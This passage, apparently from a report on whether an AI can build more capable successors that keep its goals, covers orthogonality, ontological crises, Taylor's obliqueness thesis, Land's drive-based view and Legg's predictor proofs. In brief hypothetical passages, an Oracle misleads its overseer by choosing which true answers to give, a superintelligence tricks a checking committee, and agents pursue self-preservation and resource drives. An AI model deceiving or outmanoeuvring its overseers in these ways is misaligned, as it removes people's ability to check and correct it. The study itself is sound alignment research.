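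Christiano's example is a handicap in a single race, but one that recurred with every successor would matter more. In Chalmers's example, each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last. If keeping the goal reduced each generation's capability by 5 per cent, the net gain would be 4.5 per cent, and a 100-fold increase in capability would take 105 generations instead of 49. If the reduction were 10 per cent, each generation would be slightly less capable than the one before.

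*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis to make a more modest point, roughly that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. This is a warning to anyone who builds a successor, because if intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, making the successor more intelligent does nothing to give it the right one.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains the opposite view, that evolved intelligence is never separate from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a reason to doubt that one could give an animal's intelligence a different goal, but an agent that wants its successor to share its goals isn't trying to do that. A commenter on the 2012 draft of Stuart Armstrong's defence of orthogonality, *General purpose intelligence*, proposes an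 "Upscalability thesis", that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, a significantly more intelligent agent with that goal is possible too. This thesis is much closer than orthogonality to what a builder needs, and it could be true even if there were many goals that no agent could have.

### Armstrong's restricted version

Armstrong begins the published version, *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), by saying that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being much less efficient, or impressing people who want the agent to be much less efficient. Another is proving the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being the agent could become. A Gödel statement is a sentence that a given consistent system of reasoning can't prove, so the agent couldn't achieve this goal after becoming that being. Armstrong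 also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. This matters for successors because agents with a given goal could exist at every level of intelligence even if no agent could keep that goal while moving from one level to the next.

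To show that such agents can exist, Armstrong starts with ideal ones. If an agent can measure how well it is achieving a goal, that measure can serve as a reward signal. AIXI, a mathematical agent that no computer can run, is the best possible agent at collecting reward. Armstrong then imagines giving an AIXI-like designer some goal G and asking it to design an agent that could exist in the real world and would achieve G. If the designer succeeds, a realistic agent with goal G is possible. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, since the argument uses it only to find the design.

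Someone who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G must therefore hold that even this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and that neither evolution nor any kind of training could produce such an agent. Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims. But, as he says himself, they all follow if no such agent can exist, because the designer would then have nothing to find. The thought experiment makes it harder to believe that such an agent is impossible, particularly when the goal is as plain as making paperclips, but it doesn't independently show that one is possible.

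Expressing a goal as a reward can also change it. In a draft, Armstrong treated AIXI as able to maximise any utility function. A commenter pointed out that it can maximise only a reward that reaches it through its senses, not a quantity in the outside world, and Armstrong changed the wording. An agent that wants its paperclip counter to rise will make paperclips only as long as that is the best way to raise the counter. A builder that wanted actual paperclips would therefore fail to pass on its own goal if it gave its successor this one.

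Armstrong's argument about superintelligence also depends on there being builders with many different goals. He argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, and human goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's. He goes further by imagining a machine that combines two programs, one whose only goal is to survive and another that threatens to erase the first unless it pursues the goal G. The threat changes what the first program works towards without making it less intelligent, as a gun to the head would for a person.

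### Convergence on a few goals

Armstrong then considers superintelligent machines that people build, directly or through other machines. Opponents of his thesis can make a strong claim, which he calls convergence, that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. Or they can make a weaker claim, which he calls incompleteness, that no such machine could have goals from certain large categories.

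He thinks that convergence sounds plausible only when people describe it in terms of rational beings and morality. It sounds absurd as the claim that all very efficient algorithms would do the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. If convergence is true, then for the vast majority of goals G, all of the following must hold:

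1. A superintelligence with goal G is possible.
2. There is an entity with goal G that is capable of building a superintelligence.
3. Every attempt by this entity to build a superintelligence with goal G fails, and the machine ends up with some other goal.
4. This happens even if the entity knows about the convergence and tries to prevent it.
5. If the entity improves itself in stages instead, it can't keep goal G that way either.

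Armstrong takes the first two from his earlier arguments and finds it hard to believe the other three alongside them. Omohundro's argument supports this doubt, because a builder that expects its successor's goals to change will try every method it can think of to prevent that. It would be odd if all of them failed for nearly every goal.

But if convergence means that every attempt fails for the vast majority of goals, denying it implies only that some attempts succeed for a fair number of goals. Most attempts could still fail, and so could any particular agent's. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts should all lead to the same few goals, when accidents and bad programming could just as well produce a wide variety. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that all superintelligent machines will become moral, but it doesn't help a builder whose attempt fails, because the builder's goal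 is lost whether or not failed successors share the same goals.

A commenter on the draft describes a possibility between these two. Perhaps a machine can have goal G, but any slight change in its values starts a drift towards one particular "right" goal. A builder could then pass G on only if it made no mistakes, and an ordinary builder would make at least small ones.

### A human-level agent with a superintelligent adviser

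Armstrong's composite system comes closest to showing how an agent could gain intelligence without risking its goal. An Oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose a human-level agent with goal G has access to an Oracle. The agent asks what would happen if it took each of several actions, then takes the one that best achieves G. Armstrong argues that the agent and the Oracle together are a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who thinks a superintelligence can't have goal G must also think nobody can build an Oracle.

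The composite avoids putting the goal G into a new, more intelligent mind, because G stays in the old one. The agent could also ask its Oracle how to build a better Oracle, and repeat this for as long as better ones were possible. The system would become more capable each time, while the part that holds the goal would stay the same.

How capable the agent became would depend on how it and the Oracle divided the work. If the agent has to think of every plan itself, it can't search very far. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and checking them all at a million questions a second would take about three million years. The Oracle would therefore need to search for good plans and suggest them to the agent. Armstrong replies that any superintelligence must already be able to devise actions and predict their results, and that it would be strange if this skill worked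 only for certain goals.

The agent also has to understand the answers well enough to tell which outcome is best. This is easy if it only has to count paperclips, but harder if it wants a just society and the Oracle describes institutions that no human-level mind can understand. The Oracle must not have goals of its own that affect which plans it suggests, because it could mislead the agent by choosing which accurate answers to give. Armstrong discusses a related system in which a committee of human-level AIs checks a superintelligence's actions. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is capable enough to trick any such committee. The composite is therefore most convincing when the gap in intelligence is moderate.

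### From "can exist" to "this agent can build it"

Most of these arguments concern whether a suitable successor is possible, but an agent that wants to build one also has to find it. One of Yudkowsky's arguments for orthogonality is that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them has a given property has that many chances to be true. But the same number, which has about 300,000 digits, makes it hopeless to find the right mind by trying them one after another, so the agent would need a better search method.

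The builders in Armstrong's thought experiments also have advantages that a real agent may lack. One is an ideal designer with unlimited computation, and another is a society with a million years to work. The society doesn't need to want G, since Armstrong allows that someone might bribe or threaten it into doing the work. If such a builder could succeed, the successor can exist, but an agent that wants G and has ten years and one data centre may still be unable to build it. Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being practically easy to build, even for people who already know how to build the intelligence.

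Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but don't prove it. He also says that his case against incompleteness is weaker than his case against convergence, because it is more plausible that some types of goal are unreachable, despite being possible in theory, than that nearly all types are unreachable.

It matters which goals, if any, are unreachable. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance, though less than 50%, that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems that examine and modify themselves. One possible reason is that such a system can reliably retrain itself only towards goals about its own sense data. If some goals are unreachable, he thinks human values are much more likely to be among them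 than making paperclips.

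## The objection that goals change as understanding grows

An agent has to describe its goal in terms of things it believes exist, and a more intelligent successor may not believe in the same things. Suppose an agent wants as much diamond as possible and thinks of diamond as a substance with no gaps in it. It then learns that matter consists of atoms with gaps between them, so no gem contains the substance its goal describes.

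The agent could conclude that diamond doesn't exist. Every possible future would then score zero, and it would have no reason to prefer one to another. Most people would think it more sensible to decide that diamond had been carbon atoms all along, each bound to four others. But that takes a rule for translating the new description into the old one, and the old goal didn't include one. The agent must decide whether to count the atoms on a gem's surface, which have fewer than four carbon neighbours, and whether to count lonsdaleite, a rare mineral in which each carbon atom has four carbon neighbours but the layers stack differently.

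The agent also has to choose what to measure. While it believed diamond was one uniform substance, more diamond by weight was always more by volume, so the agent didn't need to choose between them. But carbon atoms vary in weight, and a diamond of carbon-14 weighs about 17 per cent more than one with the same number of carbon-12 atoms. The agent will therefore prefer heavier atoms if it cares about weight, but not if it counts atoms.

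In *ontology identification*, Yudkowsky compares the question of carbon-14 to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to value a creature that has only some of those parts, and knowing the biology doesn't settle this. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* makes the diamond goal precise by counting the time that nuclei with six protons and any number of neutrons spend bound to exactly four others. This definition includes carbon-14 only because someone who already knew about neutrons chose to include it.

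Failing to translate a goal can make an agent behave very oddly. Yudkowsky imagines a diamond-seeking agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, its simplest available explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then ignores the diamonds around it and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. Asking its programmers for help may not work, because the agent's definition of a programmer has the same problem.

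Yudkowsky expects such problems to arise well before an AI discovers new physics. A more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause them, and a more capable successor is likely to have one.

### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) studies the problem in a simple mathematical setting. An ontology is the set of objects and concepts an agent uses to describe the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. One way to avoid this is to give the agent a goal about its own sensations, which stay the same whatever it believes about atoms. De Blanc rejects this because, as with the paperclip counter, builders care about the world, not about a signal.

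Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁, and let U be a utility function on the states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The value of a new state s is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones. If the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new ontology's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two ontologies should also predict similar sensations. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest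 total.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five cells. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the program, with probabilities rounded. The last column adds a different goal, standing in the third of the four old cells.

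| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the agent should obviously go to the new right end. The other goal is harder to translate. In a corridor of four cells, the third from the left is also the second from the right. With five cells these are different places, and the map matches the old cell to the second from the right. An agent that had meant "two steps from the left end" would end up in the wrong cell. The map preserves how the corridor behaves, but the corridor's behavior doesn't determine which description the agent cared about when both fit the same cell.

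De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and only if the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and the calculation is impractical for large ontologies.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) had already brought these crises into the debate about orthogonality. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor developed the objection further in 2024. Taylor rejects the strong form of orthogonality, on which an agent with a given goal needn't be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal requires. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, "diagonality", that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor instead proposes the "obliqueness thesis", that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree, and that agents don't divide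 neatly into beliefs that change and values that stay fixed.

Taylor bases one argument on de Blanc's problem. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, so if goals can't be translated from the old ontology into the new one, they will vary with intelligence. Taylor finds the existing translation methods unsatisfying and doubts that a satisfactory one exists, but would drop this argument if somebody found one.

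Another argument is based on the limited time and memory of real agents. In the standard model, a rational agent assigns a probability to every possibility and a utility to every outcome, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. No agent can do all of that calculation in a complicated world. Taylor argues that less intelligent agents will therefore have untidy preferences, while highly intelligent ones will be under pressure to tidy theirs, because others can exploit an agent whose preferences are circular.

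Omohundro's traveller drives in circles because its preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago are circular. Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the circle, but each reversal puts a different city first. A smarter traveller has to change its preferences, and the original ones don't determine which city should come first. This is a good argument against assuming that an agent with inconsistent preferences has one definite goal to pass on. It is much weaker when applied to an agent whose goal was consistent from the start.

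### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor also argues that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose an agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(r(a, w))

where P(w) is the probability it gives to the world being w, and r(a, w) is the outcome of the action in that world. Take any statement e about the world, and let [e(w)] be 1 if the statement is true in w and 0 if it is false. Now give a second agent these beliefs and values:

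P′(w) = P(w) · (1 + [e(w)]) / Z

U′ = U / (1 + [e(w)])

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The second agent gives twice as much weight to worlds where e is true but cares half as much about what happens in them. When it multiplies probability by utility, the two changes cancel and leave the first agent's total divided by Z. Since Z is the same for every action, the two agents always choose alike. (Outcomes have to record whether e was true, so that U′ can depend on it.)

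For example, suppose one person thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain, gains 6 from having an umbrella in the rain and loses 4 by carrying one on a dry day. The expected gain from taking it is 3 − 2 = 1. A second person puts the chance of rain at 2/3 and also loses 4 on a dry day, but gains only 3 in the rain, so the expected gain is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. Both take the umbrella, and they would still make the same choice as each other if the dry-day loss changed by the same amount for both.

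Beliefs clearly change as intelligence increases. Taylor argues that if the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary, values probably change too. Taylor points out that Yudkowsky's argument about aliens who pay for paperclips itself relies on replacing a strange desire with a strange belief.

Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about untidy preferences, and it has a large gap. If both agents learn by the usual rules of probability, they will always choose alike, and neither's utility function will change. The trade therefore doesn't cause values to drift. An agent that builds a successor also may not need to infer its goal from its own behaviour, because it may be able to read the goal in its own program.

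### Logical induction and reflection

Taylor uses logical induction to model an agent that is still working things out. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It runs a betting market in which the traders are computer programs, a theorem prover settles the bets, and the prices serve as probabilities. A computer could run it in principle, but it needs far too much computation to be practical.

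Some statements can never be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, so the theorem prover never settles bets on them. Different markets can settle on different final prices for such a statement, which counts against diagonality. But nobody can generally tell in advance which statements these are, and their prices still change as the market makes them consistent with the prices of other statements. The market therefore has no separate set of prices that further reasoning leaves unchanged.

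Now suppose the market also prices the value of outcomes, with outcome A at 0.8 and outcome B at 0.4. The theorem prover then shows that A and B are the same outcome under two descriptions. Traders can profit from the difference until the prices meet, perhaps at 0.5 or 0.7, and the agent's values have then changed because it did some mathematics. Taylor adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tried for some time and failed to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary updating from a fixed starting point.

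However, a designer doesn't have to let the market set the goal. The goal could be a fixed formula, with the market only estimating its value in each case. For example, a chess program's evaluation of a position changes as it searches, but its definition of checkmate doesn't. This answers Taylor's argument for any goal we can define in terms that will keep making sense. Checkmate is easy to define this way, but defining a diamond raises the problem of translation again.

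Reflection can also uncover symmetries, where an agent has been treating two things differently and can find no difference that justifies it. For instance, some people think survival requires keeping the same atoms, until they learn that physics doesn't distinguish one carbon atom from another of the same kind. Taylor also mentions caution about bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Few people want to refuse the second bet, so many who learn of the proof decide they were too cautious about the first.

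Taylor observes that people who have thought more about these questions are more likely to accept the surprising answers, and finds it hard to see this as people applying new information to unchanged values. But people who enjoy such arguments may already have been inclined to accept the answers. In some of the cases, people also seem to be correcting how they pursue their goals rather than changing the goals, since a person who stops refusing good bets may still want the same things as before.

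The thesis doesn't specify how much values change. On a scale where 0 degrees means that intelligence completely determines values and 90 degrees means that the two are independent, Taylor's rough guess is 3 degrees. Taylor adds that it is unclear what question this estimate answers.

### Land's view that intelligence becomes the goal

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that values change toward Omohundro's drives, which include preserving oneself, acquiring resources and becoming more capable. These drives help with almost any final goal, but Land holds that they are the only final goals that matter. In Land's view, nature has only produced final values by exaggerating something that began as a means. Land considers the drive to become more intelligent the greatest of these drives, and expects a mind devoted to it to defeat any mind that serves some other purpose. Land doesn't predict that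 such minds will be kind to people.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing this pill means refusing to trust thought itself. But Gandhi can decide to refuse by reasoning about the risk, even though he can't know the outcome. If he thinks the pill has a substantial chance of making him cruel, he has a good reason to refuse it or to ask for a much smaller dose.

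One critic of Land asks where a superintelligence's decision to drop its final goal would come from. Intelligence is useful for every goal, which explains why an agent would seek it, but not why the agent would abandon the goal that led it to do so. In a later discussion, Taylor suggests that a mind might have one simple part that scores possible futures and other parts that keep getting smarter. The smarter parts could develop drives of their own and find ways around the simple one. That could well happen, but it would be a design fault that a careful builder would try to prevent, rather than a sign that the mind had realized its old goal wasn't worth pursuing.

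Taylor also accepts that a paperclip maximiser might spend most of the universe's history becoming more intelligent and turn to paperclips only near the end. For a very long time, nobody could tell its behaviour apart from that of a mind that wanted intelligence for its own sake.

### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, defends a version of Land's view. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that such a goal is a plausible result of training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace argues that an agent that wants paperclips has to keep translating between its best theory of physics and the human concept of a paperclip. A rival that only wants more intelligence and more options doesn't have to do this, so such rivals should win over time.

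In an analogy from human history, lumpenspace argues that the urge to explore the next valley broadened as human thinking expanded, and people now map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. This does look like a change in goals, but Omohundro's argument never applied to evolution or to early humans, who couldn't inspect their drives and choose which ones to pass on.

Whether selection removes a goal depends on how much the goal slows growth and how long the competition lasts. Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal resources. One grows by 10 per cent each round and the other by 9.9 per cent, because it uses some of its resources for translation. The faster kind needs about 5,000 rounds to hold 99 per cent of their combined resources. But 5,000 rounds of 10 per cent growth would multiply its resources by about 10²⁰⁷, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.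 Growth would have to stop long before the slower kind's share fell to 1 per cent. A larger difference in growth rates, or a fight over the remaining resources, could still eliminate the slower kind.

Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either. One critic points out that thinking uses energy, so once nobody can find new sources of energy, the simplest machines that can copy themselves and spread might win. A commenter on the essay gives ants as an example of success without much intelligence. Defenders reply that intelligence makes up for the energy it uses by helping to find new resources, and that people could wipe out the ants' advantages by changing their surroundings. That is true of ants, but it doesn't show that more intelligence keeps helping at every level.

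In the essay, lumpenspace says the hardest case for the argument is an agent that wins outright before competition has had time to change it. Lumpenspace replies that even an agent without rivals has to repair itself, supervise its descendants and prepare for threats it can't predict, and that intelligence helps with all of these. In the discussion, lumpenspace compares such an agent to the British Empire, which dominated its world and then declined. But these tasks give the agent a reason to become more intelligent, not a reason to change its goals, since an agent that wants paperclips can do all of them in order to make paperclips.

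Several critics objected that the essay attacks a position nobody holds, since people who worry about AI have long said that keeping a goal through changes of ontology is difficult. One also argued that it is often easy, because physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Someone else replied that losing a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. Both examples seem right. A new ontology threatens a goal that refers to something the new ontology leaves out, and taste in art doesn't refer to the foundations of physics.

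Another critic responded to the suggestion that a very intelligent agent would notice that its goal was an accident of training by pointing out that people know evolution gave them their love of their children and still love them. The essay lists observations that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.

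### Hänni's endless task

In his seventh note, *alignment is infinite*, Hänni argues that becoming more intelligent without losing what one cares about is a task that never ends. There are endlessly many new ways of thinking to consider, and each may need its own careful examination. He doesn't believe anyone could write a fixed procedure in advance for deciding which ones to adopt, or a textbook for a growing mind to follow; the mind would have to keep writing new textbooks as it grew.

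People usually understand a new way of thinking only once they are using it, which is part of the difficulty. Hänni doubts that a clever person in 1900 could have prepared for the internet, or that humans without language could have prepared for language. Mathematicians used Euclid's method of reasoning from axioms for about two thousand years before Gödel and others discovered some of its most important properties.

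Hänni argues against solving the problem once and for all, but he thinks each single step can be a finite and quite solvable problem. Humanity next year will be slightly more capable than humanity now, and no worse a thing to have created. He also considers it fine to become smarter by learning more mathematics.

A long series of fairly safe steps may still be dangerous. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving an agent's values, the chance of preserving them through 1,000 steps is about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero as steps are added. The agent can avoid this only if the steps become safer as it goes. If the first step carries a 1 per cent risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent, however many steps there are. Hänni's demand that a mind bring its full and growing understanding to every step is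 a reason to hope that the risk will shrink in roughly this way. But later steps also involve stranger ways of thinking, and he gives no reason in his note to expect the understanding to grow faster than the difficulty.

Hänni makes an exception for what he calls strange values. An agent might be content to launch simple probes that turn most of the galaxy's planets into diamond, and then destroy itself. Its task would be finite, so it could stop learning to think once it had finished. But he thinks nearly all values require a mind to keep becoming more capable.

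### What counts as keeping a goal

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that think as it does in that respect. An agent that wants only paperclips is stable in its goal, because it tries to build only other agents that want paperclips. An agent that accepts any result above some threshold is not stable in that respect, because it would also approve of a successor that always seeks the best possible result, since that would clear the threshold too.

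This supports the claim that a growing mind would try to resist the changes that Taylor and Land describe, but it doesn't guarantee that the mind would succeed. According to Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an agent that wants to keep its preferences stable also needs skill at self-modification. A less skilled agent may not know of any improvement that would preserve its preferences, and would then have to stay as it is or risk changing them.

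Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes cases where minds of different kinds each want to stay the kind they are. Land's view requires reflection to bring all minds to the same goal. If final goals are like Yudkowsky's cases, reflection alone won't do this, though competition still might.

Even an agent with a stable goal needs a way to interpret that goal after an ontological crisis. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, when something an agent values turns out to be made of certain parts, the agent should value those parts, in that arrangement, just as it valued the whole. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that the universe contains no real warmth, and despair. Or they could accept that warmth is this motion, and go on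 preferring warm summers to cold winters. One test is to ask what they would have valued if they had always known what heat was.

The rule works well for heat because the old and new descriptions match closely. It is harder to apply if people had also been counting the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth, because they then have to decide whether to value two different things or drop one. The article also concedes that consistency doesn't require anyone to follow the rule, since a person who stops caring about warmth is as consistent as one who values moving particles. It instead appeals to people who haven't yet decided, arguing that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing. A builder could give a successor this rule, but would still have to settle the unclear cases or trust the successor to settle them.

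Wei Dai, who has written about ontological crises in people, replied to Taylor that the practical situation is much the same if the obliqueness thesis is true. He argued that it matters just as much which superintelligences people build, as long as these can end up with different values and people could recognise only some of those values as their own. Dai also noted that Yudkowsky had recognised similar complications early on. Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" aims at what people would want if they knew more and thought better, so it is already based on the assumption that their stated values would change.

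Dai then asked whether Taylor meant the more drastic claim that people's present values are their real ones and that perhaps no superintelligence can share them. Whether a successor can share the goal of the agent that wanted diamond depends on what that agent would say on first hearing about atoms. If it would accept only a perfectly continuous substance, no successor that understands chemistry can hope to achieve its goal. If it would accept carbon atoms instead, a successor can share its goal, but two successors could disagree about carbon-14 and both claim to share that goal.

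## Proofs about whether a best possible mind exists

Mathematicians can define what counts as a mind and how to score it, then prove whether every mind could be outscored by another, but the answer depends on the definitions they choose.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studies a very simple kind of mind called a predictor, a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It can use any amount of time and memory, as long as it always gives an answer. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first. Legg considers only computable sequences, those that some program can print, because no program could learn the others.

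Legg proves that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any such predictor p, we can construct a computable sequence that p always gets wrong by making each bit the opposite of p's guess from the bits before it. For example, if p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie, the sequence is 101010...

| Sequence so far | p's guess | Next bit |
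|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a program p predicts each bit of a sequence from the bits before it. If the sequence is 101010… and p guesses 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, p gets every bit wrong. Another program can print this sequence by running p and reversing its guesses, and that program is only slightly longer than p. The same construction works against any such predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complicated than the predictor itself.

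Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor p. A program can simulate p to estimate which bit p is less likely to guess, then print that bit, so p does no better than a coin toss. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used this type of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) generalises Putnam's argument to show that no starting assumptions are suitable for learning everything.

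### No computable predictor is maximal

Legg's theorem shows that every predictor has a gap, but not that every predictor has a superior, since two predictors with different gaps might each learn something the other can't. This report adds a corollary, not found in Legg's paper, which shows that every predictor does have a superior.

Let ω be the sequence that defeats p. Define a new predictor, p⁺, which computes the beginning of ω and compares it with the string seen so far. If they match, p⁺ predicts the next bit of ω. Otherwise, it makes the same prediction as p.

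The predictor p⁺ is always right on ω. Any other sequence differs from ω at some point, and after that point p⁺ makes the same guesses as p, so it learns the sequence if p does. Therefore p⁺ learns every sequence that p learns, plus ω. If we rank predictors by the sequences they learn, p⁺ ranks above p, so no computable predictor is maximal.

The gain is tiny. The predictor p in the example learns only sequences that eventually become all 0s or all 1s. Its improved version, p⁺, learns those and 101010…, but it doesn't learn 010101…, which differs from ω at the first bit. Improving p⁺ in the same way adds 0110101010…, and doing it again adds 1100101010…. Repeating this forever would never add 010101…, because each step adds a sequence that the current predictor gets entirely wrong, whereas p gets every second bit of 010101… right and the later versions keep falling back on p. An endless series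 of strictly better predictors can therefore fail to learn a very simple pattern.

No insight is needed to produce these improvements, since one short program can turn any predictor into a better one. (On Alexander's measure, which uses ordinals, a machine working alone can't design its superior.)

The corollary also depends on ignoring early mistakes. If a sequence first differs from ω at bit k, then p⁺ makes k − 2 more correct guesses on it than p does. For half of all sequences k is 1, so p⁺ makes one more mistake than p. Anyone who counts mistakes would have to weigh these small losses against the larger gains on sequences that resemble ω.

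### How long a general predictor has to be

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Legg proves that for any n, some predictor of about n bits learns every sequence of complexity at most n.

This predictor has a built-in number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits print forever. Before each guess, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, then copies one that matches the sequence so far. Without h, it could stop too early or wait forever, because a program that has printed nothing for an hour might be about to print something or might be stuck. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such programs, so h takes only about n bits to write down.

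No predictor that is much shorter can do the same job. Every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, so a much shorter one would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn. A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however irregular the beginning.

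In Hänni's discussion of the fastest program of a given length, whether a best mind exists overall depends on whether longer programs keep doing better. For learning sequences, they do. Capability on this scale is unbounded, because for every n some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and reaching a much higher n always takes a longer program.

However, most of this extra ability has no practical use. Legg also proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that a program can print within a limit of almost 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit. At the 300th bit, that limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that require ever longer predictors take even more steps, so nobody could keep generating them in practice.

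This supports Byrnes's view that a single finite learning algorithm can find whatever is worth finding, but only on a test that ignores time. Legg's short predictor could need around 10⁶¹ steps to guess roughly the hundredth bit, and there is no limit on how many mistakes it makes before it stops making them. Like Hänni in his reply to Byrnes, Legg suggests studying speed, specifically how quickly predictors learn. He warns that this is a much harder problem.

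### Where proof gives out

Legg's last theorem limits what anyone can prove about these predictors. If a consistent system of axioms can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", then once n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of this form, even though infinitely many of them are true. For reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, Legg puts the limit on n at around 1,000 bits.

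To see why, suppose the system proved such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could go through every possible proof until it found this one, and then print the predictor p. This program would be a short description of p, because it would need only a fixed amount of code for the search and about 20 bits to specify n. But a predictor this powerful has no description much shorter than a million bits, so no such proof exists.

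A builder needs some way to check that its successor is more capable. Under this theorem, it can still prove that the successor is better than itself, since the proof that p⁺ surpasses p takes a few lines and works for every predictor, however complex. But beyond a moderate complexity, it can't prove that either of them has reached a particular level. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly a matter of experiment.

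### A measure with a maximum

Legg argues that these results also apply to agents that act, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. But on a well-known measure of such agents, one of them is the best. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turn their definition of intelligence into a formula. An agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. Always guessing one head works best if the coins are fair, but a good agent would notice if they weren't.

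An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Here each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 3-bit environment counts 128 times as much as a 10-bit one. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the only answer marked correct for the next number is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the sequence and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence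 by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

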